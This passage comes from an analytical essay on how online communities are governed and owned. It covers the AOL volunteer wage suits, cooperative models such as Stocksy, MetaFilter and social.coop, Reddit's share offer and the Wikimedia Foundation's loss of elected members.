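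Linux, the free operating system, is a harder case for Schneider. Its founder, Linus Torvalds, wrote Git in 2005 to help developers keep track of changes. Git gives every developer a complete copy of the code and makes no copy the official one, so it has no feudal default. Torvalds nevertheless went on deciding what goes into Linux, so removing that default from the software did not make the project democratic. Schneider explains that somebody had to choose the official version, and that the developers' email list, with its own administrators, served that purpose. A simpler explanation is that the developers accepted Torvalds's authority because he had started the project.

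### Two early experiments with voting

LambdaMOO was a virtual house made of text, where players typed commands to walk between rooms, talk and build things. It ran on a computer at Xerox PARC, a corporate research laboratory in California. In December 1992 its administrators, known as wizards, announced that they would stop making social decisions and act only as technicians.

The players got a system of petitions instead. According to Stanford University's *lambda moo*, a petition with ten signatures went to the wizards, who checked whether it was suitable for a vote. It then needed signatures equal to 5% of the average number of votes cast in past ballots. The ballot lasted two weeks, and a proposal passed if it got at least twice as many votes for as against. Volunteer players also arbitrated disputes and could impose almost any punishment, including deleting someone's character.

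This was effective voice, but it depended on the wizards, who had to write the code to carry out each result. In 1996 they announced that they were "reintroducing wizardly fiat". Schneider emphasises their legal argument that as long as LambdaMOO ran on one real machine, somebody would be responsible for how people used it. Congress had reduced that risk the same year, with the law that now protects Facebook and Reddit.

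The wizards had other reasons too. *Shutdown-petition*, a post on the Dallas Makerspace forum, reproduces part of their notice, in which they wrote that no clear line separates technical decisions from social ones, and that they could no longer bear the harassment they got whenever they failed to draw it. They still let players vote to shut LambdaMOO down, which would happen after eight weeks if at least half of the votes were in favour. That was a lower threshold than for changing a rule, which still needed two-thirds.

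Amy Bruckman, who had experience of Xerox PARC, told Schneider that the wizards rarely ruled by fiat, and mostly did so because players had voted for features that the maintainers couldn't build. LambdaMOO is therefore a weak example of tyranny, but it does show that a vote has little effect if the people with the passwords stop honouring it.

OneNet, a network of bulletin boards, had a constitution and a board. Its founder, Scott Converse, told Schneider that the members voted him out of power. Schneider has only Converse's word for this, but people rarely make up stories about being voted out. The members could probably remove him more easily because OneNet linked many boards, and he couldn't have shut them all down.

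Other groups have also held elections using ordinary software. OFTC's *Mission Statement* describes a chat network with a written constitution, elections and an ombudsman who hears complaints against staff. Python, a programming language, had a "benevolent dictator", Guido van Rossum, for almost thirty years. When he resigned in 2018, its developers chose an elected council of five to replace him, using their existing procedure for changing the language. Wikipedia's editors also elect their administrators, although the wiki software they use gives one administrator sole control of each new site.

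Schneider can fairly reply that these groups had to do a lot of extra work. The software slows democracy down, and a group that has no procedure yet, or too few people willing to write one, will probably never become democratic.

### Why investors need a sale

The companies that own large sites also keep contributors out, and software isn't the reason. Schneider blames the way these companies raise money. A venture capital fund invests other people's money in young companies and usually has to return it within about ten years. To do that, it must sell its shares, so the companies it backs have to aim for a sale to a bigger company or a stock market listing.

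Both options favour whoever can pay most. A group of 100,000 contributors would have needed $18,000 each to match the $1.8 billion that Prosus paid for Stack Overflow.

Founders who list their company can sell most of it without losing control, by means of dual-class shares like Reddit's. Facebook had them too when it went public in 2012. If the founder owns a fraction f of the stock, with ten votes per share, and everyone else's shares carry one vote, then the founder's part of the vote is

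V = 10f / (10f + 1 − f)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder with 20% of the stock has 71% of the votes, and keeps a majority with anything over about 9% of the stock. The other investors accept this because they expect the shares to gain value.

Schneider suggests that founders got the idea of permanent control from online groups, where whoever starts a group stays in charge. This is the least convincing part of his argument, because the Ford family kept special voting shares when its car company went public in 1956, decades before online groups existed.

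Dual-class shares also weaken the financial explanation because, if investors will accept having little say, a company could issue the shares with more votes to a body that contributors elect. Schneider has advised dozens of founders who want to hand their company to its users or workers rather than sell it, an idea he calls exit to community. He lists dual-class shares among the methods, along with trusts, cooperatives and non-profits. Investors might not object to contributors having votes as long as they could still sell their own shares at a good price. The bigger obstacle is that founders have to give up control voluntarily, and few want to.

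Attempts to give contributors ordinary shares have run into legal obstacles. In 2018 Uber and Airbnb asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, how they could distribute stock to drivers and hosts before going public. They argued that part-owners would be more loyal. By Schneider's account, the commission in effect refused because its rules were made for investors and employees and didn't fit people who work through an online network. Airbnb instead set up an advisory board, which let hosts express their views but gave them no ownership. Reddit's moderators would fit the rules even less well, since they have neither invested money nor received wages, while drivers and hosts at least earn money from the platforms.

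Finance is a good explanation for why the biggest commercial sites hardly ever hold elections, but it doesn't explain why hobby forums and email lists, which have no investors, hardly ever hold them either.

### The AOL volunteers

Labour law gives companies another reason to keep their distance from contributors. They learned this from America Online (AOL), which sold access to the internet and to its own chat rooms and message boards. Salon (1999) reported that more than 10,000 volunteers helped to run the chat rooms and boards, and that other companies with volunteers, such as GeoCities and iVillage, also had reason to worry about the wage laws.

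For *America Online volunteers* (2009), Hector Postigo obtained records of a US Department of Labor investigation, including interviews with 40 volunteers. The work they described closely resembled a job. New chat hosts took four online classes and an exam, then spent at least two months working alongside an experienced host. They had a 67-page manual, worked at least two two-hour shifts a week and filed reports on them. AOL called its early volunteers "remote staff" and let them edit its official pages with the company's development tool.

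AOL volunteers originally got two free hours online for each hour they worked. AOL charged by the hour, and one volunteer put the average monthly bill for people like them at $300 to $500, so the free hours were valuable. In 1996 AOL introduced unlimited access for $19.95 a month and replaced the hourly credits with a free account. For someone volunteering four hours a week, the account was worth about $1.15 per hour of work.

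AOL then proposed to charge volunteers $5 a month for these accounts. The volunteers had plenty of affective voice, but some lost their positions for using it. According to InternetNews' *AOL Volunteers Sue For Back Wages*, a volunteer named Brian Williams organised a strike in the autumn of 1996 and says AOL dismissed him for it. Another volunteer helped children with their homework. Many of his colleagues were professional teachers, and he suggested that AOL donate part of the profit from their work to educational charities. When he called on them to organise, AOL dismissed him as well.

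AOL knew by then that it had a legal problem. A former volunteer, Erol Trobee, had sued for about $600 in unused credits and shown the court a manual that described his duties as those of an employee. AOL settled. Its lawyer John Gardiner warned in a 1996 memo that the volunteers' position had elements of employment. He recommended treating them as contractors, outsourcing their work or hiring them. He also believed that putting another organisation between AOL and the volunteers would let AOL keep benefiting from their work without looking like their employer. AOL soon moved the volunteers into a separate organisation. It also stopped calling them staff and took away their editing tool.

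Williams and another former volunteer, Kelly Hallisey, sued AOL for back wages in 1999 on behalf of an estimated 10,000 people. Their lawyer thought AOL might owe $20 million. PLANSPONSOR's *DOL Will Sit Out AOL Case* reported that the Labor Department closed its investigation in 2001 and left the matter to the courts. By then other volunteers had filed a second suit, in California, for four years' pay at $6.25 an hour.

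AOL ended the volunteer programme in 2005. It eventually settled the 1999 suit for $15 million, according to the blog Coyote Communications and a later lawsuit covered by Courthouse News. The blog dates the court's final approval to May 2010. Divided among the 14,000 volunteers in Postigo's account, the settlement would have been about $1,070 each before legal fees. Because AOL settled, no court decided whether the volunteers had been employees.

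### What companies may accept for free

The volunteers' lawyer described American courts' treatment of online contributors too broadly in arguing that federal law doesn't allow people to donate their labour to a profit-making business. Federal wage law covers employees, so a court first asks whether someone was an employee. People who work without any promise or expectation of pay generally are not. On this basis, a court dismissed a claim by people who had written reviews for Yelp, a site that rates local businesses. According to the National Law Review, Yelp had rewarded them with titles such as "Duke" and "Duchess", which are not wages.

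Benefits in kind can count as pay. The leading case concerns the Alamo Foundation, a religious non-profit that housed and fed people it had rehabilitated, who worked for it without cash pay. According to the law firm Troutman's *Overtime Update* (2013), the Supreme Court held that they were employees, even though they did not consider themselves so, because they worked in expectation of those benefits. The free accounts AOL gave its volunteers could be challenged on the same ground. A company can therefore accept unpaid posts and thank people with badges, but it runs a greater risk of being treated as their employer if it gives them something of monetary value, especially if it also trains them and assigns them shifts.

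Labour law doesn't prevent a company from letting contributors vote, since a vote on moderation policy is hardly a wage. Shares or a cut of the profits would be legally riskier, because contributors might then be working in expectation of them. Labour law therefore helps explain why hosts don't pay volunteers, but not why they don't give them a binding say in decisions.

Schneider also argues that after AOL's troubles, platforms stopped giving moderators small perks and offered them "the perk of unchecked power" instead. If so, elections on a forum would threaten the host's supply of free labour, because moderators would lose that reward.

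The timing only partly supports this explanation, because Usenet moderators had the same unchecked power in the 1980s and got no free accounts. The AOL case may have discouraged companies from trying other rewards, but it did not create this one. Schneider also cites no internal document in which a company chose to reward moderators with power. He does cite a survey of Reddit users by Wang and colleagues, which found that top-down rule and democracy gave moderators different psychological benefits. Moderators would therefore lose some benefits and gain others if their forums became more democratic.

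Postigo's findings support Schneider more. He concludes that the relationship between AOL and its volunteers broke down less over money than over control of their work. The interviews he read came from a wage investigation, where volunteers had every reason to talk about money, so it is striking how much the loss of their editing tool and their independence mattered to them. But they wanted control over what they made, and a volunteer could want that without wanting to rule over other users.

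### Whether communities would use better tools

Schneider accepts that one-person rule is often sensible and efficient, particularly when a community is new. Most communities never get past that stage. He cites a study of servers for the game Minecraft, by Frey and Sumner, in which the median server lasted eight weeks and more than half of the administrators never attracted a single committed member. Servers like these don't need a constitution. It makes sense for a founder to start with all the power, but software that provides no way to hand any of it over is harder to defend when a community is ten years old and has 100,000 members.

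Several researchers have built software that helps online communities govern themselves. PolicyKit, which Amy Zhang, Grant Hugh and Michael Bernstein introduced in 2020, lets a community on Reddit or the chat service Slack write its rules as short programs. A rule might send every appeal against a ban to a jury of ten random members. The program would pick the jury, count the votes and, if the appeal succeeded, lift the ban without an administrator's approval. This addresses Schneider's worry that an administrator could ignore the result, although the administrator could still uninstall the program. Modpol, from Schneider's own laboratory, offers decision procedures as modules that a group can combine.

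CommunityRule, another of the laboratory's projects, is a website where a group can assemble and publish its rules. Schneider's team consulted open-source projects and mutual aid groups that formed early in the COVID-19 pandemic when developing it. The first version was a list of questions, but in the current one users drag blocks such as a board or a vote into place, and other groups can copy the result. People found the ready-made templates useful enough that the team published them as a booklet in 2021. CommunityRule doesn't change anybody's permissions, so a group that adopts an elected board still depends on its administrator to carry out the board's decisions.

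Schneider describes his laboratory's projects as "proofs of concept" and admits that much of his argument is "untested supposition". He explains how the team designed CommunityRule but doesn't say how many groups followed the rules they published. Software that can count votes and carry out the result makes democracy possible for groups that already want it, but whether many others would start to want it matters more for Schneider's thesis.

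His own experience as a voter was discouraging. In 2021 he became a steward of GitcoinDAO, an organisation that had taken over a platform for cryptocurrency donations. Token holders could vote on proposals or delegate their votes to stewards. He soon fell behind on the forum posts, chat channels and calls, often didn't understand what the proposals would do, and remembers casting only one vote, in a test poll about pineapple on pizza.

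One professor's experience doesn't prove much, and a system that allocates votes by tokens held is closer to a company than to a garden club. But if an expert on online democracy can't keep up with a single organisation, ordinary contributors who use a dozen sites will do no better. Schneider acknowledges the problem and thinks some communities should leave more decisions to trustees, elected representatives or randomly chosen juries.

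## The case for contributor ownership, and how cooperative communities work

Schneider failed to keep up with one organisation, but he still supports the idea that users should own the sites they depend on. He has promoted it since 2014, when the lawyer Janelle Orsi told a conference in San Francisco that companies in the "sharing economy" should share their ownership and wealth with users. Later that year Trebor Scholz, who teaches culture and media at the New School in New York, proposed that workers own the apps they use to find work, and called this platform cooperativism. Schneider took up the idea days later in an article for Shareable, an online magazine, and in November 2015 he and Scholz held the movement's first conference.

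Scholz was thinking mainly of people like Uber drivers. Sandoval (2019) points out in *Entrepreneurial Activism?* that Scholz's ten principles are almost all about working conditions, from decent pay to the right to log off. But the argument carries over to volunteers fairly well. The people who use a platform create most of its value. Its owners want a return on their investment, so they have reason to collect more data, show more ads or charge more, and the users can't stop them. If the users owned the platform, nobody else could profit at their expense. *An Internet of Ownership*, an essay on the movement's experiments, attributes surveillance and the abuse of workers at least partly to the failure to share ownership and governance with the people affected.

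User ownership doesn't guarantee privacy, though some supporters say it does. Shareable, for example, claims that cooperatives, "by the very nature" of belonging to their users, would have to do their utmost to protect privacy. But the members of a cooperative can vote to sell their data, and they have a good reason to if the money comes back to them as a dividend.

### Who the members are

A cooperative exists to benefit its members, so it has to decide who they are. In a user-owned cooperative, they are the customers. The members of Modo, a car-sharing service in Vancouver, own it and vote on how it is run. Modo grew from 16 members in 1997 to more than 16,000 by 2016. In a worker-owned cooperative, the members are the people who earn their living there. A multi-stakeholder cooperative has several classes of member, often with separate seats on the board.

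Volunteer contributors don't fit neatly into the first two types, because they work on the site like employees and use it like customers. If everyone with an account can vote, people who have never posted may outvote the moderators. If only writers and moderators can vote, most readers have no say in a site they may rely on. The Media Coop, a Canadian news organisation, deals with this by having three kinds of member: readers, contributors and editors. (Data cooperatives, which manage their members' rights over data without owning the site it came from, are a separate idea.)

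### Votes, reserves and dividends

A cooperative's members normally have one vote each. They elect the board and must approve changes to the rules and any merger or closure. The board and its managers decide nearly everything else, so in most cooperatives the board would decide on a deal with an AI developer, unless the rules reserved that decision for the members.

The cooperative's earnings after costs go first into reserves. It needs reserves more than an ordinary company does because it can't easily sell shares to raise money in a bad year. The board may then pay out some of the rest as a patronage dividend, in proportion to how much business each member did with the cooperative. A farmer who delivers twice as much wheat as a neighbour gets twice the dividend but still has only one vote.

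A cooperative that needs more money can borrow it, or sell investors shares that pay a limited dividend and carry no vote. Such shares rarely suit venture capital funds, which rely on very large returns from a few investments to cover their losses on many others. Some cooperatives instead sell community shares, which give each holder one vote regardless of how many shares they buy.

Members may also be tempted to sell the whole organisation. In the 1990s the members of several British building societies, mortgage lenders owned by their savers and borrowers, voted to turn them into banks in exchange for free shares. Speculators opened accounts at the societies they thought would convert next. Nationwide, the largest society that stayed mutual, discouraged them by making new members sign over any such windfall to charity. Other cooperatives bar members from selling their shares and buy them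 back at the original price. Some countries also require a dissolved cooperative's remaining assets to go to other cooperatives or to charity.

### Dividing a million dollars

Suppose an online community run as a cooperative has 10,000 members and earns $1,000,000 from licensing its archive to AI developers. If it keeps 30% in reserve and splits the remaining $700,000 equally, each member receives $70.

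Now suppose 500 of the members did 60% of the work. If each member's dividend is proportional to their work, those 500 share $420,000 and the other 9,500 share $280,000.

| | The 500 most active members | The other 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work | 60% | 40% |
| Equal dividend, each | $70 | $70 |
| Dividend by work, each | $840 | about $29 |
| Share of the votes | 5% | 95% |

Payment by work costs each of the 9,500 about $41, and they can easily vote it down. The 500 could threaten to leave. But even without them, the others would get more from an equal split than from payment by work, as long as the cooperative could distribute more than $280,000, which is only 40% of the original sum. The archive might well earn that much for years, because the 500 can't take their old posts with them. A majority of members can therefore exploit the most active contributors much as a company can.

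The members would also have to agree on how to measure work, such as whether deleting a hundred spam posts is worth more than one good answer about a boiler. If the cooperative pays by the comment, it will get more comments, many of them pointless. People who care about the site could argue over the right measure for months, and whoever lost would resent it. In Hansmann's theory, this sort of disagreement is one of the costs of ownership.

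Members would agree more easily on a large offer for the site, so rules against selling out matter. If someone offered $20 million, an equal split would give each member $2,000, or almost 29 years of the equal dividend. If the rules required the proceeds to go to another cooperative, members would get nothing from the sale and have little reason to vote for it.

### Stocksy United

Stocksy United, based in Victoria, British Columbia, has a simple way to measure its members' work because they sell it. It licenses their photographs and video to advertisers, publishers and other clients. Its founders had previously sold another photo agency, iStock, to Getty Images. According to Love's *Co-op Stands Out In Stock Photo Industry*, they started Stocksy in 2013 with 220 artists, and it grew to 1,900 members in 85 countries. It could grow that much because members voted to remove a cap on membership,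 as GDUSA's *Stocksy member owners open door to new contributors* reported. Artists still have to apply, and Stocksy can turn them down.

The rules that Stocksy United adopted in 2018 create three classes of member. Class A is for up to five senior advisers, Class B for full-time staff and contractors, and Class C for the artists. Each member has one vote, but each class elects its own directors. Class A may elect up to five of the nine directors, and Classes B and C up to two each. Five advisers can therefore choose a majority of the board, although Stocksy describes itself as artist-owned.

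The artists have some protection. The board can't do business unless a director from each class is present, and most directors must be non-employees. Members can also propose resolutions. According to The Independent's *Stocksy United*, a member posts an idea, however vague, in an online forum, and the others get an email asking whether to take it further. If 10% of all the members vote yes, the idea goes to the board. Under the rules, though, even a resolution that wins a majority goes to Stocksy's headquarters, which decides how urgent it is and how to carry it out. This process gives members more than affective voice, but a determined manager could delay a resolution for a long time.

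The patronage dividend comes last in the order of payments, after reserves, old losses and any charitable gifts. The advisers and the staff get 5% each, and the artists get 90%, divided in proportion to their royalties:

artist's payment = 90% of the dividend × (artist's royalties ÷ all artists' royalties)

If the board set a dividend of $100,000, an artist who had earned 1% of the royalties would receive $900. Nobody has to argue about whose work matters more because clients have already put a price on every picture, whereas posts on a discussion forum have no such prices.

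Most of the artists' money comes from royalties, which Stocksy United's *What are Stocksy's values and principles* puts at 50% to 75% of each licence. Shareable wrote in 2016 that Stocksy had paid its artists several million dollars in surplus, but Stocksy's revenue in 2014 was only $3.7 million, so the surplus figure probably includes royalties. A higher royalty rate may be the main benefit artists get from the cooperative. Their shares aren't an investment, because each artist holds only one, which costs $1, can't be transferred, and is worth $1 when they leave.

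Stocksy United refuses AI-generated pictures, and artists may not use generative tools even to remove a logo. It explains that artists must own the copyright in what they upload, and that the US Copyright Office does not recognise copyright in work produced by generative AI. A "Made with AI" label could also damage clients' trust.

This policy covers what artists may upload, not whether Stocksy may license their existing pictures for training AI. The 2018 rules do not require a members' vote on such a licence. Unless an artist's own contract forbids it, the board could approve one even if both of the artists' directors voted against it. The artists could respond with a resolution, but headquarters would decide how to implement it. Owning the company does not automatically give artists a veto over AI training, so they would need a rule that does.

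### Buying a site, or being given one

Stocksy was a cooperative from the start, but most large communities already have owners. Shareable thought the easiest way to create a platform cooperative was to start an ordinary company with investors' money and later sell it to its users. Mannan, partly in an article with Schneider, worked out three ways to make such a transfer, called an "exit to community", using an invented start-up as the example. A trust could buy shares and hold them for the users. The company could break up into a network of local groups coordinated by a cooperative. Or it could link its shares to digital tokens and distribute the tokens to users.

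For social media companies with users worldwide, Mannan prefers a trust, or a Dutch type of foundation that holds shares on other people's behalf. Representatives of the users would sit on its committee or board and cast the votes that come with the shares. Users wouldn't have to follow every decision, which might have helped Schneider at GitcoinDAO, but they would have to monitor their representatives.

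The WELL was cheap enough for its members to buy. It began in California in 1985 as one of the first online communities, and the magazine Salon acquired it in 1999. By 2012 it had fewer than 3,000 paying members. Salon laid off the WELL's staff and looked for a buyer. Eleven long-time members formed a company and bought it for a reported $400,000, or around $150 per subscriber. The WELL is still running on subscriptions more than a decade later.

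Only the eleven members who put up the money became owners, though people often describe this as members buying their own community. The other subscribers still pay for a service and have no vote on who runs it. The buyers knew the community and cared about it, which made them much safer owners than a stranger who wanted the domain name. Still, it is an investor-owned company, and its subscribers depend on the eleven and whoever succeeds them.

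MetaFilter, a discussion site founded in 1999, was given to its new owner as a gift. New_ Public's *MetaFilter’s rule-laden mini-utopia* quotes a former owner's figures for 2014: 12,000 to 15,000 members active each day and about 80 million readers a year. Advertising was then the site's main source of income, but it has since largely given up advertising. By 2022 its owner was Jessamyn West, a former moderator. MetaFilter says that having a single owner make all the decisions led to burnout and bottlenecks.

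West's first attempt to share power, a volunteer Steering Committee set up in 2022, did not work. MetaFilter's *Steering Committee Charter* (2023) gave the committee 12 members and a wide role in policy, code and finance, although staff screened the candidates before users voted. It soon ran into restrictions on what volunteers may do for a profit-making company, as AOL had. A cautious host may have to choose between keeping volunteers out of management and giving up its status as a business. West chose the latter and donated her company to the MetaFilter Community Foundation, which registered in Delaware as a non-profit in November 2024.

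Finding people to run the foundation was hard too. Several members of its first board dropped out, and MetaFilter's *MeFi Nonprofit Update, April 30, 2024* (2024) mentions children, jobs and time zones as reasons the meetings didn't suit everyone. In March 2025 the interim board had three members.

MetaFilter Community Foundation's *Bylaws* (2025) defines members by their activity on the site. Anyone over 18 who has been registered for six months can vote once they have earned 20 points. A front-page post earns five points and any other post or comment earns one, but favouriting someone else's post earns no points. Members can stay anonymous, which matters because people on the site have known each other by pseudonyms for twenty years. The document's date is incomplete, with the day in June left blank.

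MetaFilter's members have real formal power. The foundation can't merge, dissolve or sell its main assets without their approval, whereas Stack Overflow's users had no vote when its owners sold it to Prosus in 2021. The board chooses three directors, and members elect the rest. But the board also sets its own size, from three to twelve seats, so members might elect nine directors or, in theory, none.

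Two of the rules on changing the bylaws conflict. One requires the members' approval. The other lets two-thirds of the board make a change unless two-thirds of the members at a meeting veto it. If there were 1,000 members, a meeting would need 250 of them, so 167 votes could be enough for a veto. But if the board didn't want to call that meeting, 400 members would have to ask for it, more than twice the number who could pass the veto.

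The bylaws are also unclear about AI. Members must approve any "sale, pledge, lease, or other transfer" of assets outside ordinary business. A board could argue that a data licence needs no approval because the foundation still owns everything it had before. Rules for a similar site should probably mention data licensing by name.

MetaFilter's finances remained tight in 2026. It had a net loss in February, broke even in March and lost about $2,000 in April. It lost another $2,000 in May, according to its newsletter *Best Of #3* (2026), which also asks readers for $5 donations. The board publishes its minutes and invites everyone to online town halls. In the spring, it had to take on one of its own directors as a temporary moderator. *Best Of #1* (2026) also announces new options for people who want to wipe their accounts and a way for members to comment on moderators' decisions. Both might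 appeal to Stack Overflow's users, some of whom reported being suspended for deleting their answers.

### A social network for £27 a year

In 2017, Schneider helped start social.coop, a server on the Mastodon network that grew out of a campaign for Twitter's users to buy the company. Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Democratizing Social Media* names his co-founders as Matthew Cropp, who promoted employee ownership in Vermont, and the developer Mayel de Borniol. Anyone who accepts the code of conduct can apply to join. Members pay what they can and make decisions on Loomio, a website for group discussion and voting. Todd-Brown, a member who posted on the server when it had 489 active users, says members decide strategy on Loomio and small working groups carry it out.

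Social.coop's *Budget 2025* shows how little such a server costs. Members contributed £13,208, or about £27 for each active user. Hosting cost £824. The largest expense was about £5,850 in small stipends for the people who looked after the finances, technology, community and organisation. Social.coop also gave roughly £380 each to ten other projects that members had helped to choose. It spent £632 more than it took in, after a surplus of £2,510 in 2024, and finished with £26,617 in the bank, enough to cover almost two years of spending at the same rate.

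One member of the finance group approves each expense, and another cooperative, which holds the money, pays it. Any member can look up the transactions online. No one receives a dividend, so the members have never had to decide whose posts are worth more. But the stipends are too small to live on, and if the volunteers who run the server had to charge a normal wage, £27 a year would pay for little of their work.

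Turnout has been a problem at Social.coop. The founders decided against requiring a minimum turnout when they drafted the bylaws. In Social.coop's *Preliminary bylaws approval process* (2017), de Borniol explained that a minimum "might just freeze us to a standstill". The drawback became clear in 2023, when Meta announced that its new service Threads would connect to Mastodon servers, and some members wanted to block it. In *The Threads dilemma*, Belshaw recalls that someone who had taken no part in the discussion suddenly called a vote, and only 68 people voted. Having no minimum lets a small cooperative make decisions when few members vote, but it also gives an advantage to whoever chooses when to call the vote.

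### What Reddit offered

Reddit has twice offered its contributors something like ownership. In 2020 it began testing Community Points in a few forums, including one about cryptocurrency, where the points were called Moons. People earned points when others upvoted their posts and comments, and moderators also received a share. The points were tokens on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so holders could sell them. They also gave people extra weight in forum polls, in proportion to the points they had earned, but points bought from someone else didn't count.

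Points gave their holders no say over Reddit's own policies and no claim on its profits. Holders had no vote on Reddit's decision to end the programme, and Moons lost most of their market value within a day of the announcement in October 2023.

At its stock market listing in March 2024, Reddit let some users and moderators buy shares at $34, the price that large investors paid. It reserved 8% of the shares on offer, about 1.76 million, for them and for people connected with the company, such as friends and relatives of employees. Only US residents could take part, and users with more upvotes or a longer record of moderating had priority. Buyers could sell immediately, and the price closed at $50.44 on the first day, a gain of about $164 on ten shares.

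These were real shares, with a vote and a claim on any distributions the company might make. But contributing to Reddit only gave people priority in buying shares, which they still had to pay for. A moderator with $340 to spend got ten votes, while a hedge fund could get a million. If users had bought every reserved share, they would have owned about 1% of the company and, because of its dual-class shares, held far less than 1% of the votes. The offer was generous to loyal users and proved profitable for those who sold early, but it did nothing to make Reddit answerable to its moderators.

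### Do cooperatives last?

Cooperatives in general survive rather well. Quebec's economic development ministry found in 2008 that 62% of the province's new cooperatives were still operating after five years, compared with 35% of other new businesses. After ten years, the figures were 44% and 20%. In Uruguay, Gabriel Burdín (2014) found that worker-run firms had a 29% lower risk of closure than conventional firms, after allowing for differences such as size and industry. Part of the advantage may come from selection, because it takes a determined group to set up a cooperative.

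Those figures mostly describe farms, shops, housing and factories. There is less evidence on platform cooperatives, which have to compete with companies that can lose money for years to attract users. Sandoval looked through the movement's own directory and found established businesses such as Stocksy, ideas that were still asking for donations, and projects that had shut down. The entry for Gratipay, which let people make regular payments to open-source programmers, read "2012–2017. RIP". Gratipay charged no fixed fee and relied on voluntary payments for its own income. Users liked this, but it brought in too little to keep Gratipay running.

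The successful cases had financial help that other communities can't count on. Stocksy's founders had already sold a company, eleven members of The WELL were willing to invest, and MetaFilter's owner gave the site away. Social.coop needed very little money because it runs on free software that other people wrote. Cooperatives can also share the cost of developing software. Mannan studied The Mobility Factory, through which several electric car-sharing cooperatives in Europe jointly own their booking platform. Volunteer communities could do the same with moderation tools or defences against scraping bots.

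### Whether the market changes cooperatives

Sandoval doubts that cooperatives can change much even if they survive. A cooperative that wants to pay its members has to sell something, compete with companies that may treat people worse, and keep its costs down. Its members then have to impose on themselves the discipline they objected to in an employer. Sandoval quotes Marx's phrase that they "become their own capitalists". She also objects to treating social problems as business opportunities, because people who are busy founding enterprises may stop demanding public services and stronger labour laws.

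Online communities also face a difficult choice about whether to charge for their work. Wikipedia gives its text away, and Sandoval mentions publishers that have sold its articles as printed books. Allowing this lets companies profit from unpaid work, but a community that charges for its text to pay the writers stops being a commons that everyone can use. AI has made the choice more pressing because the companies that now want the text are much richer than the book publishers were.

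Michel Bauwens and Vasilis Kostakis have suggested a compromise, which Sandoval discusses. A community could adopt a licence that makes its work free for non-commercial use but requires companies to pay. This might suit a new site, but it would do little for Stack Overflow or Wikipedia, whose contributors have already given everyone permission to use what they wrote. It also depends on the law, because a company with a legal right to mine public text doesn't need a licence.

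A better reply to Sandoval is that volunteer communities face less market pressure than her examples. Hosting social.coop costs £824 a year, and its members aren't trying to earn a living from it. They don't have to grow, beat Facebook or cut anyone's wages. MetaFilter is more exposed because it pays for moderation every month, but it can respond to a $2,000 loss by asking for donations, whereas an investor might have wanted more advertising. These communities give up size, however. A server with a few hundred active users can't replace Reddit, and a cooperative as large as Reddit would have large bills and so face most of the pressures Sandoval describes.

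Competition can also push a cooperative toward what its members want. Stocksy bans AI-generated pictures partly because clients might otherwise lose trust in it, and the ban also protects the artists from competing with such pictures in its collection. But Stocksy calls the ban a cautious approach while the law is changing, and promises to tell its members if the legal position shifts. If clients began to ask for AI pictures and courts began to protect those pictures, the artists' interests would conflict with market demand, and the artists would have two votes on a board of up to nine.

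## The case for a non-profit that holds the community in trust

Stocksy's artists own their company, but its other directors can outvote them. Another way to protect contributors is to have no owners. A non-profit holds the site's name, servers and money, and nobody may take a profit from them. An open licence keeps the text free for everyone, and anyone who dislikes the host can copy the whole project and continue it elsewhere. If these protections work, contributors have little to fear from the host and hardly need a vote.

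The Wikimedia Foundation is the best test of this argument. It has all these protections, yet for twenty years some of its editors have wanted a binding vote.

### Protection without owners

Hansmann treats a non-profit as a firm without owners. He thinks this form suits firms whose patrons can't check how their money is used, and where ownership by any group of patrons would be costly. Someone who gives Wikipedia $20 can't tell whether it paid for a server or a consultant, and someone who gives it 20 hours is in much the same position. Ownership by hundreds of thousands of scattered editors would also be costly.

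The drawback of a non-profit is that nobody with a financial stake watches the managers. They can't pay themselves a dividend, but they can pay themselves high salaries, start projects nobody asked for, or ignore the editors.

An American charity can't turn itself into a business and keep its assets. It may sell them for a fair price, but the money has to stay in charitable use. CouchSurfing never had the full protection of this rule, because the tax authorities refused it charitable status before it became a company.

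The open licence protects the text even if the charity fails. A future Wikimedia board could shut down Wikipedia, but it could not restrict access to the articles as Gracenote did with its song titles, because other people already have complete copies.

Wikipedia's editors used the right to copy as early as 2002, when the encyclopedia still belonged to Bomis, a web company that Jimmy Wales had co-founded. When Larry Sanger, whom Bomis had paid to organise the project, mentioned possible advertising, many of the Spanish-speaking editors copied their articles to a server at the University of Seville and continued working there. Wikipedia moved from a .com address to a .org address later that year, and Wales created the foundation in 2003. Edgar Enyedy, who led the Spanish editors, believes that their departure kept advertising off Wikipedia. The timing is consistent with this, though Bomis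 was also short of money by then.

A fork would be much harder now. The articles are still easy to copy, but the foundation would keep the name, the web address and the donors. Editors who left Wikipedia would also have to compete with the foundation, which supported the editors who left Wikitravel.

### How the foundation lost its members

Editors have a great deal of power over Wikipedia's content. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia banned text written by language models, and the rule didn't need the foundation's approval. According to *Paris Syndrome* (2026), a post on the blog The Wikipedian, the proposal passed with overwhelming support. The proposal's author was a French doctoral student in AI who had also founded a group to encourage responsible AI tools for editors.

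The foundation controls the staff, the budget and most of the software. In the summer of 2026 it disbanded its Community Tech team, six people who built tools that volunteers had asked for. A separate non-profit that works on medical articles set up its own team to do some of that work. Editors can sometimes stop a change by protesting, as they did with AI-written article summaries in 2025, but they can't make the foundation hire a programmer.

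Under the foundation's first bylaws, from 2004, people who edited under a user name could qualify as members, and members elected two of the five trustees. In December 2006 the board rewrote the bylaws and abolished membership. Defenders of the change said the membership scheme had never really operated, since the foundation kept no list of members. Critics asked how a board could take away members' rights without consulting them.

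This changed legal rights as well as vocabulary. The members of a non-profit can usually sue if its board breaks the bylaws, as the members of Schneider's mother's garden club could. An editor who isn't a member generally can't, and has to rely on a state attorney general choosing to act.

The board kept holding votes after 2006, but they are officially recommendations. Kolbe, Soni and HaeB (2025) explain this in *The election that isn't*, an article in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper. A board that legally appoints its own members is called self-perpetuating, even if it holds advisory votes.

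Contributors have never chosen the whole board. The Signpost's *Board restructuring* (2008) reported a plan for them to elect three of ten trustees. Chapters, the national organisations that support Wikipedia, would select two more, but the board asked them to pick people who would serve the foundation's interests rather than represent the chapters. By 2025 the board had twelve seats. It filled five itself and reserved one for Jimmy Wales, while contributors and affiliates (the chapters and similar groups) helped choose the other six.

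The board can also remove someone the voters chose. It dismissed James Heilman, a Canadian doctor, in December 2015, a few months after editors had elected him. He says this was partly because he pushed for more openness about a planned search engine. Editors elected him again in 2017, and the board let him take his seat. An advisory vote can therefore put pressure on a board, though Heilman waited more than a year to return.

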